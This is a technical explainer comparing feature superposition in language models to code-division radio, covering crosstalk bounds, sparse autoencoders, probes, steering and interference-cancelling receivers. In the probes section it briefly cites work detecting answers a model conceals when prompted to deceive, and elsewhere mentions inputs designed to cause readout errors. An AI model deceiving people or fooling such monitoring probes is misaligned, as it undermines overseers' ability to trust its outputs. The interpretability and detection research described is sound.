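# Superposition in neural networks as code-division multiplexing: crosstalk, capacity and interference cancellation

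## Background: feature superposition and code-division multiplexing

In feature superposition, a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that a sentence is a question or that a text is about a medical diagnosis. Code-division multiplexing is a radio technique that sends several signals over one channel at once, each multiplied by its own code. When the signals belong to different users, the technique is called code-division multiple access (CDMA). Much of the world's third-generation mobile telephony used CDMA.

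When the signals outnumber the dimensions or the codes overlap, a reading of one signal picks up part of the others, which is called crosstalk or interference. Radio engineers worked out how large crosstalk gets, how many users fit on a channel and how a receiver can subtract the interference. Anyone who wants to detect or change a single feature inside a language model faces the same questions. Some of these features matter for safety, such as one that indicates the model is concealing information.

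### Activations, features and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, d is 768. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which this list is a running sum called the residual stream. Every component of the network reads the sum and adds its output for later components to use. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) writes the activation at any layer as an exact sum of the outputs of all earlier components.

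That the activation is a sum of component outputs follows from the architecture. That it is also a sum of features is a hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and the strength of the feature scales that direction. The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adds a residual for whatever the features leave unexplained:

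$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, w_i + \xi$$

Here h is the activation, N is the number of features the layer stores, and w_i is the direction of feature i, a unit vector with d components. The strength f_i is zero when feature i is absent, k is the number of features with nonzero strength on a given input, and ξ is the residual. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear, so a feature may depend on the input in a complicated way.

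A space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another, so if N exceeds d, some directions must overlap. To read feature i, one takes the inner product of the activation with a readout direction v:

$$v \cdot h = (v \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v \cdot w_j)\, f_j + v \cdot \xi$$

The first term is the signal, the sum over the other features is the crosstalk, and the last term is noise. The simplest readout, which radio engineers call a matched filter, sets v equal to w_i.

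Shi and colleagues define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated error. This definition applies to directions rather than individual neurons. If two features are each aligned with a different neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular, so there is no crosstalk.

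In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such an arrangement. They trained very small networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and the loss weighted errors on some features more heavily than errors on others. The network computed h = Wf, where the columns of W are the feature directions, and then ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset and the ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. With five features, two dimensions and dense inputs, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. With sparse inputs, it stored more features than it had dimensions. In runs with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the extra features first appeared in antipodal pairs, two features on one axis with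 opposite signs, and other geometric arrangements followed as sparsity increased. Without the ReLU, the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one axis. Each is present with probability p and strength 1, and h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It fails only when both are present and cancel, so its expected squared error is 2p². A network that stores one feature and always outputs zero for the other has an error of p. At p = 0.05, the errors are 0.005 with the shared axis and 0.05 without it. A purely linear readout of the shared axis does much worse than the ReLU decoder, explaining only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) generalises the advantage of superposition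 and derives that, for independent features with equal and small firing probabilities, a network without superposition is never optimal.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what their results implied for real networks. Four years later, superposition in large language models is still an assumption, which *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) says researchers "commonly" make. The main support for it is indirect evidence that methods that presuppose superposition find interpretable directions.

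### How a code-division system works

In a code-division system, each user has a code, a fixed sequence of d numbers called chips, which are usually +1 or −1. To send a symbol, a single number such as +1 or −1, the user multiplies each chip by it and transmits the result. The channel adds all transmissions chip by chip. The receiver then correlates the sum with the desired user's code by multiplying the two sequences chip by chip, adding the products and dividing by d. *The Magic of Superposition* (2021), a survey of simultaneous transmission in wireless systems, calls this step despreading.

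In an example with four-chip codes, user A has (1, 1, 1, 1) and user B has (1, −1, 1, −1). The products of their chips sum to zero, so the two codes are orthogonal. User C has (1, 1, 1, −1), which overlaps both other codes because its products with each sum to 2, or one half after division by 4. Without noise, the receiver obtains the following.

| Symbols sent by A, B, C | Sum on the channel | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
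|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, silent | (0, 2, 0, 2) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| +1, −1, +1 | (1, 3, 1, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| +1, +1, silent | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When C is silent, the receiver reads A and B exactly. When C transmits, half of its symbol leaks into each of the other readings, so A's reading rises from 1 to 1.5 and B's from −1 to −0.5. C's own reading is correct only because the contributions from A (+0.5) and B (−0.5) cancel. If A and B both send +1 while C is silent, their contributions add up to a reading of 1 for C, and the receiver cannot tell from that reading alone whether C sent +1 or nothing.

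Four chips allow four orthogonal codes, so an engineer could have given C one of the two left over. A fifth user's code would have to overlap with at least one of the others. The mobile standard IS-95 used 64 orthogonal codes to separate the signals a base station sent to phones. In the other direction, the phones moved and their signals did not arrive in step, which spoiled orthogonality, so the system used pseudo-random codes that overlap slightly. *The Magic of Superposition* notes that non-orthogonal codes ease the synchronisation problem and admit more users, but cause interference.

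### The correspondence

Dividing every code by the square root of d gives it length 1. The received signal then has the same equation as the activation h, and the terms of the two equations correspond one to one.

| Code-division radio | Neural network | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| User | Feature | i, from 1 to N |
| Code | Direction | w_i |
| Chips per code | Dimensions of the activation | d |
| Symbol, as received | Strength of the feature | f_i |
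| Users transmitting at the moment | Features active on the input | k |
| Sum on the channel | Activation | h |
| Channel noise | Unexplained residual | ξ |
| Codebook | Dictionary of directions | w_1 to w_N |
| Receiver | Probe, sparse autoencoder or next layer | v, for a linear readout |

The entry for the receiver covers devices that have very different information about the codes. Training fits the next layer jointly with the directions it reads. A probe, which is a classifier for one named property, gets its direction from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder must infer the whole codebook from the sums alone. A base station normally has every code in use because the system assigned them. The noise entry is also imprecise, since ξ may contain features that nobody has listed.

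The entry for k matters most when choosing a radio model. Most features are inactive on any given input, so a telephone cell in which every user with a code is talking is a poor match. A better one is random access, where a large population of devices shares a channel and each transmits only occasionally. *On-Off Random Access Channels* (Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal, 2009) analyses this case. Each of N users has a codeword of length d and transmits it with a small probability, so that there are fewer active users than dimensions and far fewer dimensions than users. The receiver has to identify which users transmitted. Cellular networks use such signals to register a phone's presence, page it or request a time slot.

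Two details of their model fit features well. The signal strength of an active user is unknown in advance, as is the strength of a feature before a probe reads it. Each user also sends at most one bit, without the protection of an error-correcting code, and a feature that contributes one number to one activation lacks that protection too. The classical theory of multiple access instead fixes the number of users and lets transmissions grow longer, so that codes can protect every message. When the values of the features matter as well as which ones are active, the radio counterpart is the setting of *Characterization of Coded Random Access with Compressive Sensing based Multi-User Detection* (2014), in which the receiver jointly estimates the activity and data of sporadic CDMA users.

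The antipodal pair also works only because features are often silent. Its two features can share one dimension because they are never negative and seldom active together. Two radio users who constantly send +1 or −1 could not share a single chip this way, because the receiver would get only the difference between their symbols.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Most work on superposition describes it in terms of compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long vector with few nonzero entries from a smaller number of linear measurements. Elhage and colleagues made the link in 2022. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) builds on it, while *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls the classical results suggestive and notes that theory had not yet established clear bounds for language models. In 2009, Fletcher and colleagues showed that for large codebooks with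 random Gaussian entries, finding which users are transmitting on a shared channel is mathematically the same problem as finding the nonzero entries in compressed sensing. This equivalence is the main reason to expect results about radio receivers to be relevant to features in neural networks.

Earlier work treated superposed vectors directly as a communication channel. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) calculated how much information can be read back after random code vectors are added together, and found a maximum of about 0.5 bits per neuron. The vectors came from hyperdimensional computing, a method that gives each symbol a long random vector and builds data structures by adding and transforming these vectors. In the same field, Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023) borrowed interference cancellation from communications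 in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*. Their decoder guesses all the stored symbols, then subtracts the guesses for the others and reads each symbol again, which increased the information it could recover per dimension. The decoder knows the codebook exactly, as a base station would, because the system's designer chooses it.

Some networks are designed to use codes. The networks in *MIMONets* (2023) multiply each input by a key, entry by entry, process the sum of the results, and separate the outputs with a second set of keys. This is very nearly code-division multiplexing with a neural network as the channel. Training can also produce something like a codebook that nobody designed. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reverse-engineers a small trained network and finds that it resembles a scheme of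 random sparse binary codes, in which each feature occupies its own small set of neurons.

Work on features in language models has made this comparison only briefly. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, defines linear readout as a "single-step matched-filter projection", which engineers call a correlation receiver, within a theory of compressed sensing. Wang likens the residual stream to a wide radio band in which one component can read what another writes when both are tuned to the same direction, as if to the same frequency. Codes fit superposition better than frequencies because feature directions overlap and each is spread over many dimensions, whereas separate frequency bands do not overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also describes layers as channels of limited bandwidth.

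Research on superposition in neural networks remains largely separate from research on superposition in communications. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude "superposition coding in communications" from their survey, as a separate subject that shares the name. This is reasonable for a survey of interpretability, but both subjects involve the same sum of vectors. *Deep Learning Based Near-Orthogonal Superposition Code for Short Message Transmission* (2021) describes how a sender splits a message into pieces, looks up a codeword for each piece and transmits the sum. The receiver then separates the codewords by successive cancellation or by iteratively estimating all of them together. Not all of radio theory applies to neural networks, because its usual models treat users as independent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that features that often occur together can overlap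 in a way that reinforces the signal.

### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small model trained to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input through fewer numbers than it started with. An SAE may use many more, provided that only a few are nonzero on any input, as the primer in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) explains. In the standard form, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, an encoder computes estimated strengths z and a decoder turns them back into an activation ĥ:

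$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The function σ is often a ReLU. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty λ‖z‖₁, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute strengths and pushes most of them to zero. The columns of W_dec form the learned dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-size Anthropic model. It compares a random sample of features from a one-million-feature dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. Even the best-matching neurons have almost no meaning in common with the features, so the SAE was not simply finding neurons again. However, interpretability scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and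 colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

A probe looks for one property that the researcher chooses in advance. The researcher collects activations with and without the property and fits a classifier, usually a linear one, whose weights give the readout direction v. This can take very little data. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) fits a direction on questions the model can answer, then uses it to read the answer that gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, conceals when prompted to deceive. Ten questions gave an accuracy of 0.82, and using 160 did not improve it. The signal was strongest in the middle layers. On Gemma-3, where a few dimensions have very large values that dominate the inner product, rescaling every dimension beforehand raised recognition from 0.389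 to 0.735. A successful probe shows that the property can be read from the activation, but not that the network uses it. The property may also be present when a linear probe fails, as the antipodal pair shows.

Steering changes a feature instead of reading it. The usual method adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αw_i, where α sets the strength. In radio terms, the experimenter transmits using one user's code. The opposite intervention, ablation, removes a direction. Wang deleted a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream in six models and destroyed 82 to 96% of their capacity for induction, the copying of whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Shi and colleagues rank evidence from such interventions above evidence from probes because it concerns what the network does with a feature. Interventions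 also affect more than their target. Steering shifts any later readout v that overlaps w_i by α(v · w_i), whether the experimenter intended it or not.

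## Crosstalk between near-orthogonal directions

Because feature directions overlap, steering one feature also changes the readings of others. The same overlaps cause crosstalk even without steering. When features outnumber dimensions, the total overlap has an exact minimum above zero, and random directions come close to it.

### What a matched-filter reading contains

A matched filter passes on the signal at its true strength, because w_i has length 1. Its reading r_i is

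$$r_i = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + w_i \cdot \xi$$

Only active features contribute to the crosstalk, which is the sum in the middle. As Vompa points out, an inactive feature therefore receives crosstalk from all k active features, while an active feature receives it from the other k − 1.

The consequences of crosstalk also depend on whether feature i is active. When it is inactive, its true strength is zero, so the whole reading is error, and a large enough error produces a false alarm. When it is active, the crosstalk adds to a real signal. Positive crosstalk exaggerates the feature's strength, while negative crosstalk understates it or, if large enough, hides the feature, causing a miss.

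Transformers usually normalise the activation to a standard length before a component reads it, but rescaling multiplies signal and crosstalk by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A readout direction other than w_i can reduce the crosstalk, but with a drawback that depends on the other features.

### The smallest possible overlap

Put all the overlaps into an N × N table G, with G_ij = w_i · w_j. The diagonal entries are 1 because every direction has length 1, so they add up to N, and the eigenvalues of G add up to N too. At most d of these eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions span at most d dimensions. The squares of all the entries of G add up to the same total as the squares of its eigenvalues. That total is smallest when d eigenvalues share the sum equally, at N/d each, which gives d(N/d)² = N²/d. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal leaves the total-overlap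 bound:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{N(N-d)}{d}$$

There are N(N − 1) terms in the sum. The largest squared overlap cannot be below their average, and this gives the Welch bound on the largest overlap:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}}$$

Two arrangements in the plane show how the bounds differ. Three directions 120 degrees apart have pairwise overlaps of −0.5. Their six squared overlaps add up to 1.5, the minimum for N = 3 and d = 2, and each overlap's magnitude equals the Welch bound of 0.5, so this arrangement meets both bounds. Five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon have overlaps of 0.31 with their neighbours and −0.81 with the other two directions. The squared overlaps add up to 7.5, again the minimum, but the largest overlap has a magnitude of 0.81, which is above the Welch bound of 0.61.

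The total-overlap bound holds with equality when WWᵀ = (N/d)I, where the columns of W are the directions and I is the identity matrix. The directions together then cover the space evenly. Mathematicians call such a set of unit vectors a tight frame. Coding theorists call it a set of Welch-bound-equality (WBE) sequences, as Strohmer and Heath explain in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*. The bound came out of the development of CDMA, according to *Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (2021).

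Designers of radio codes aim for this minimum because it maximises the capacity of a single cell whose users transmit in step. Ulukus and Yates (2001), in *Iterative Construction of Optimum Signature Sequence Sets in Synchronous CDMA Systems*, describe the best codes as orthogonal when there are no more users than chips, and WBE sequences when there are more. They also give a procedure in which users update their codes one at a time, using measurements from the receiver, to reach such a set. In a WBE set, each code's squared overlaps with the others add up to N/d − 1, so if all users transmit with the same power, they all suffer the same interference.

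Meeting the Welch bound is much harder. Strohmer and Heath show that equality requires a tight frame in which all overlaps have the same size, and that a real d-dimensional space allows at most d(d + 1)/2 directions in such a frame. The limit in the plane is three, so the pentagon's five directions cannot meet the bound. Even below the limit, such a frame may not exist. For five directions in three dimensions, the bound is 0.41, but the best arrangement has a largest overlap of 0.45.

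A small total overlap does not guarantee a usable code. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives the example of several copies of the same set of d perpendicular directions. The copies form a tight frame and meet the total-overlap bound exactly, but several features share each direction, and no readout can distinguish which of them is active. All of a feature's overlap is with the features that share its direction, whereas a good code spreads it thinly over many features.

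### Random directions

Random directions spread their overlap in this way without any design. Let w_i be a fixed unit vector and w_j a random one in d dimensions. The squared components of w_j along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. If one of the axes is w_i, the component along it is the overlap. A typical overlap therefore has size about 1/√d and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

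*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features are known. It uses realistic numbers, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 features active at a time. The feature directions start out random, and a short optimisation then pushes them slightly apart.

For these values of N and d, the total-overlap bound implies a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.035. Random directions give 0.036, so even a tight frame would reduce this by only 2 to 3%. There is more room to reduce the largest overlaps. In the benchmark, a feature's overlap with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, four times the Welch bound. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap to a similar degree in a language model the size of Gemma-2-2b.

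Trained models also have overlaps about as large as those between random directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) examines the language-model head, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. The mean squared overlap between its rows roughly follows 1/d across models of different widths. Random directions would produce this scaling, but so would a carefully optimised code, because the minimum mean squared overlap also approaches 1/d when N is much larger than d.

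Crosstalk close to the theoretical minimum is no evidence that training found a clever arrangement of directions, because random matrices also come close to it. Borobia and colleagues studied 40 published matrices, 24 of them decoders of sparse autoencoders and 16 taken from the layers of a language model. For each, they calculated the mean squared crosstalk that remains under the best possible linear readout and divided it by the theoretical minimum. The ratio was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 for random matrices of matching shapes, and between 1.0055 and 1.2018 for the trained matrices.

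Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model scored at most 1.0065, and they scored lower than those trained on the real model in all ten layers compared. The excess therefore seems to come from what the model has learned rather than from fitting the autoencoder, although the comparison covers only one pair of models. A 20% excess in squared crosstalk means the crosstalk itself is about 10% larger. A matched filter can't do better than the best linear readout, so for these dictionaries the random estimate is a lower limit rather than an average.

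### Adding up the crosstalk

Suppose that k features are active, each with strength f, and that their directions are random. The crosstalk on an inactive feature is then a sum of k independent terms, each with mean zero and variance f²/d. Variances add, so the sum has variance kf²/d and a standard deviation of

$$f\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so four times as many active features produce only twice the crosstalk. The ratio k/d is the active load. The formula does not include N, the number of stored features, because inactive features add nothing to the sum.

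With d = 768 and k = 34, the active load is 0.044 and the spread is 0.21 of a feature's strength. When strengths differ, kf² becomes the sum of the squared strengths. For nearly orthogonal directions, this sum is close to the squared length of the activation, so the spread is about the activation's length divided by √d. Activations in the benchmark have an average length of 28, chosen to match a layer of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, which gives a spread of about 28/√768 ≈ 1.0. Active features have mean strengths between 4 and 5, so the spread is again between 0.20 and 0.25 of a feature's strength.

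Whether a crosstalk spread of 0.21 is tolerable depends on how many features one wants to read. Suppose a receiver counts a feature as active whenever its reading exceeds half of the full strength. If the crosstalk is roughly normally distributed, an inactive feature crosses that threshold with a probability of about 0.9%. With 16,350 inactive features, this produces about 143 false alarms per input, compared with 34 features that are really active. Misses are much rarer, with at least one active feature falling below the threshold in only about one input in four.

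Raising the threshold to 0.81 cuts the false alarms to about one per input, but the receiver then misses six of the 34 active features. The difference between k and k − 1 interfering features hardly matters here. False alarms dominate because there are almost 500 times as many inactive features as active ones. N therefore has an indirect effect, since each additional feature is another chance for a false alarm.

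The normal approximation is reasonable for these calculations. Vompa simulated random directions in 64 to 512 dimensions, with up to 4,096 features and 2 to 24 active at once, and ran 40,000 trials for each combination. The approximation matched the observed failure rate more closely as failures became rarer.

Worst-case crosstalk is far larger than typical crosstalk. If no overlap exceeds μ and no strength exceeds 1, then k active features produce crosstalk of at most kμ, a limit that Shi and colleagues discuss. In the example, a maximum overlap of 0.15 gives a limit of 5.1, about 24 times the typical spread. Even a code that met the Welch bound would have a limit of 1.2, which is more than the signal. With such a code, the limit would stay below half a feature's strength only up to 14 active features.

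The limit kμ is only somewhat higher than the true worst case, even though few of a feature's neighbours are as close as the closest one. If the 34 active features were those whose directions are closest to w_i, their crosstalk would add up to nearly 4. Features that fire independently will practically never produce this combination, but features that tend to occur together might, and so might an input designed to cause readout errors. Guarantees that cover every combination of active features therefore require much wider layers than guarantees for typical combinations.

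### Two features in one dimension

The two directions in an antipodal pair, with h = f₁ − f₂, have an overlap of −1, the largest in magnitude that two different directions can have. Even so, a ReLU readout recovers both features correctly unless both are active at once. If each feature is again active independently with probability p = 0.05 and strength 1, the possible cases are as follows.

| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU readout of the two features | Best linear estimate of the first |
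|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.55 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU readout is wrong only in the last case, so its mean squared error for each feature is p², compared with a variance of p(1 − p). Shi and colleagues conclude that the readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 95% at p = 0.05 and 99% at p = 0.01.

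The best linear readout has an error of half the feature's variance for any p, because the two features vary equally and contribute equally to h. The matched filter keeps all of the signal and all of the crosstalk, and its error is slightly larger than that of always guessing the feature's average. The best linear estimate, p + h/2, halves both the signal and the crosstalk, so it is wrong even when only one feature is active.

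This limit applies to estimating a feature's strength. To detect only whether the first feature is present, one can apply a threshold at h = 0.5, a nonlinear step that the linear estimate lacks. The result is correct except when both features fire.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference between overlapping features. In alternating interference, one of two features is active and the network has to detect that the other is not. In simultaneous interference, both are active and the network has to detect both, without treating their sum as one feature at double strength. A nonlinearity handles alternating interference well because it only has to separate high readings from low ones. Simultaneous interference is harder because the network must treat medium and high readings the same way.

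For independent features, the probability of alternating interference is 2p(1 − p), which is proportional to p for rare features, and the probability of simultaneous interference is p². At p = 0.05, alternating interference is 38 times as likely. The benefit of storing a feature is also proportional to p, so as features become rarer, the benefit shrinks much more slowly than the harm from simultaneous interference. Gurnee and colleagues infer that this harm mainly determines whether a network uses superposition. Features that exclude each other cause no simultaneous interference. For instance, the phrases "social security" and "prime factors" cannot both end at the same token.

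Three directions at 120 degrees to each other behave similarly. When one feature is active with strength 1, the other two readings are −0.5, and a ReLU removes them. When two are active with strength 1, the ReLU readout identifies both but gives each a strength of 0.5. When all three are equally active, they add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from no features being active.

The pentagon, which also appeared in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, has positive overlaps too. A single active feature raises the readings of its two neighbours to 0.31. Removing this positive crosstalk requires a negative offset as well as a ReLU, but the offset also lowers the reading of the active feature. When features vary continuously in strength, the offset erases weak signals. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect superposition to degrade continuous features more than features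 that are either present or absent.

A wide layer tolerates overlap for the same reason as the antipodal pair, but it takes many active features to cause errors, rather than two. In the 768-dimensional example, a single active feature adds about 0.04 to a typical inactive feature's reading and about 0.15 to that of the closest one, so a threshold at half strength makes no mistakes. With the same directions, the normal approximation gives one false alarm in about ten inputs when ten features are active, 16 per input when 20 are active, and the 143 per input calculated above when 34 are active.

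## Reading one feature with a linear filter

A matched filter uses only the direction of the feature it reads and treats everything else in the activation as noise. Much of that noise is crosstalk from other features, whose directions and typical strengths may also be known. Since the 1980s, radio engineers working on multiuser detection have developed receivers that use this information to suppress interference. The linear receivers still compute one inner product v · h per signal and differ from the matched filter only in the choice of v.

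### Three linear receivers

Suppose a strong feature with strength 10 and a weak feature with strength 1 are active together, and the overlap between their directions is 0.2. The matched filter for the strong feature outputs 10.2, which is nearly correct, but the filter for the weak feature outputs 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. When the weak feature is absent, its filter still outputs 2, so a threshold of 0.5, half the weak feature's strength, gives a false alarm every time the strong feature is active. Engineers call this the near-far problem because a phone near a cell tower can drown out a distant one.

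Subtracting from w_w its component along w_s removes the error. The result, w_w − 0.2w_s, is orthogonal to w_s and has an inner product of 0.96 with w_w. Dividing it by 0.96 gives a filter whose output is exactly 1 when the weak feature is active and 0 when it is not, however strong the other feature is. But the filter's length is 1.02 instead of 1, which raises the variance of the noise in the output by 4%. With an overlap of 0.9, the same construction would multiply the noise variance by more than five.

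The decorrelator applies this idea to any number of interfering signals by requiring v · w_i = 1 and v · w_j = 0 for every other signal j. Tse and Hanly (1999), in *Linear Multiuser Receivers*, show that v points along the part of w_i orthogonal to all the other codes. The decorrelator removes crosstalk completely but ignores noise, which becomes a problem when the other codes fill most of the space and the orthogonal part of w_i is short.

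The MMSE filter, named for its minimum mean squared error, balances crosstalk against noise. It minimises the average of (f_i − v · h − c)² over inputs, where c is a constant offset. Setting the derivatives to zero gives v = Σ⁻¹Cov(h, f_i), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and Cov(h, f_i) lists the covariance of each component of h with the feature's strength. If the features are uncorrelated with one another and with the noise, Cov(h, f_i) is Var(f_i)w_i, and the filter becomes

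$$v = \mathrm{Var}(f_i)\,\Sigma^{-1} w_i$$

Tse and Hanly derive the same direction in two steps. The receiver first whitens the interference by transforming the space so that the interference has equal variance in every direction. It then applies a matched filter in the transformed space.

In the example with two features, the MMSE filter is proportional to w_w − 0.2a·w_s, where a = P_s/(P_s + σ²). P_s is the average power of the strong feature (its squared strength averaged over all inputs), and σ² is the noise variance along each direction. The filter is almost a decorrelator when P_s is much larger than σ², because a is then close to 1, and almost a matched filter when P_s is much smaller, because a is then close to 0.

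### Signal-to-interference ratios for random codes

Engineers compare these receivers by the signal-to-interference ratio γ, the power of the wanted signal in the reading divided by the variance of everything else. Tse and Hanly calculated it for random codes in the limit of many users and long codes. If every user has power P and there are β users per chip, the ratios are

$$\gamma_{\text{matched}} = \frac{P}{\sigma^2 + \beta P}, \qquad \gamma_{\text{decorrelator}} = \frac{P(1-\beta)}{\sigma^2}\;\;(\beta<1), \qquad \gamma_{\text{MMSE}} = \frac{P}{\sigma^2 + \dfrac{\beta P}{1+\gamma_{\text{MMSE}}}}$$

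For features, P is the squared strength f² and β is the active load k/d, so the term βP in the matched filter's formula is the crosstalk variance kf²/d from the previous section. The decorrelator has no crosstalk term, but it loses a fraction β of the signal's power, because about that fraction of a random code's squared length lies in the space spanned by the interfering codes. The MMSE formula is the matched filter's with the interference term divided by 1 + γ. Since γ then appears on both sides, finding it requires solving a quadratic equation.

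With P = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the formulas give the following ratios. The lowest load comes from the layer in the earlier examples, which has 34 active features in 768 dimensions.

| Active load | Matched filter | Decorrelator | MMSE filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.044 | 18.4 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 50 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | none | 1.0 |

These limits are useful for systems of realistic size. In Tse and Hanly's simulations with 128 chips, the ratios for individual random codes scattered by about 1 or 2 decibels around the limit, and the scatter narrowed with longer codes. The ratio is also enough to estimate error rates. Guo and Verdú, in *Randomly Spread CDMA*, explain that a linear receiver's output is a sum of signal, interference and noise, and that the interference approaches a normal distribution in large systems. Nonlinear receivers' outputs generally do not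 have this simple form.

The two receivers differ more when users have different powers. An interfering user with power P_j adds P_j/d to the interference variance of a matched filter, and this term grows without limit as P_j increases. In the MMSE formula, the same user adds (P_j/d)/(1 + γP_j/P), which never exceeds P/(γd). The harm from a very strong interferer is limited because the MMSE filter becomes nearly orthogonal to its code.

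### Filters that stay the same for every input

The decorrelator and the MMSE filter have a large advantage at low load only if the receiver knows which users are transmitting. *Spectral Efficiency and Optimal Medium Access Control of Random Access Systems* (Sun, 2008) extends the formulas to users who transmit only part of the time. The load then counts only the active users, as it should for features, but the receiver computes its filter from the codes of the users active in that time slot. For a layer with 16,384 features, this would require knowing which 34 are active, which is what a reader of the activation is trying to find out. A probe also can't change its filter with the active set, because it uses one direction v for all inputs.

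Fixed filters of this kind cannot decorrelate all N features when N is larger than d. If the N filters are the columns of a matrix V and the feature directions are the columns of W, decorrelating every feature requires VᵀW to be the N × N identity matrix, which has rank N. But V and W have only d rows, so VᵀW has rank at most d. With random directions, not even one feature has a decorrelator when N exceeds d, because the other N − 1 directions span the whole space and only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. In the plane, for example, no line is perpendicular to two of the three directions at 120 degrees.

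A pseudoinverse can replace the missing inverse, and it comes as close to decorrelation as possible in the least-squares sense. For equal powers, random Gaussian codes, a load β above 1 and no noise, Sun's formula for this receiver gives a ratio of 1/(β − 1), compared with 1/β for the matched filter. A fixed filter has to treat all N features as possible interferers, so β is N/d, or 21.3 in the example, and the pseudoinverse improves the ratio by only 5%.

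An MMSE filter exists for any number of features, but it may be no improvement either. For uncorrelated features, the covariance of the activations is

$$\Sigma = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{Var}(f_j)\, w_j w_j^{\top} + \sigma^2 I$$

If all variances are equal and the directions form a tight frame, the sum is a multiple of the identity matrix, and so is Σ. Substituting Σ = sI into the formula for the filter gives v = (Var(f_i)/s)w_i. This is the matched filter multiplied by a constant, which changes the scale of the reading but not the ratio of signal to crosstalk. Random directions nearly form a tight frame, so the same result holds approximately for them. A fixed linear correction therefore helps noticeably only when the features have unequal variances, are correlated, or have directions concentrated in part of the space.

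Tse and Hanly make the same point about radio. If a few users use very long codes, the interference is nearly white, and if a great many users use short codes, averaging makes it white. The MMSE receiver gains most when the number of users and the code length are both large and comparable. They also report that with carefully optimised codes, a channel can support as many users with the matched filter as with the MMSE receiver.

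Under their formula for unequal powers, a fixed filter gains little in the example layer. Each of the 16,384 features is active on 0.2% of inputs, so it contributes only 0.2% of its full power to the average interference. With the noise level used in the table, the best fixed filter has a ratio of 19.0, compared with 18.4 for the matched filter and 95.6 for a receiver that has the list of active features. Under the normal approximation, the chance that interference exceeds half the signal is 1.6% with the matched filter and 1.5% with the best fixed filter, and would be about one in two million with the list.

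Features in real models are unlikely to be equally common. For equally strong features at a ratio of about 20, the formula implies that an MMSE filter halves the interference variance from a feature active on 5% of inputs, cuts it to about a sixth for one active on 40%, and barely changes it for one active on 0.05%. The reduction depends on the feature's variance over all inputs, and so on both how often the feature is active and how strong it is.

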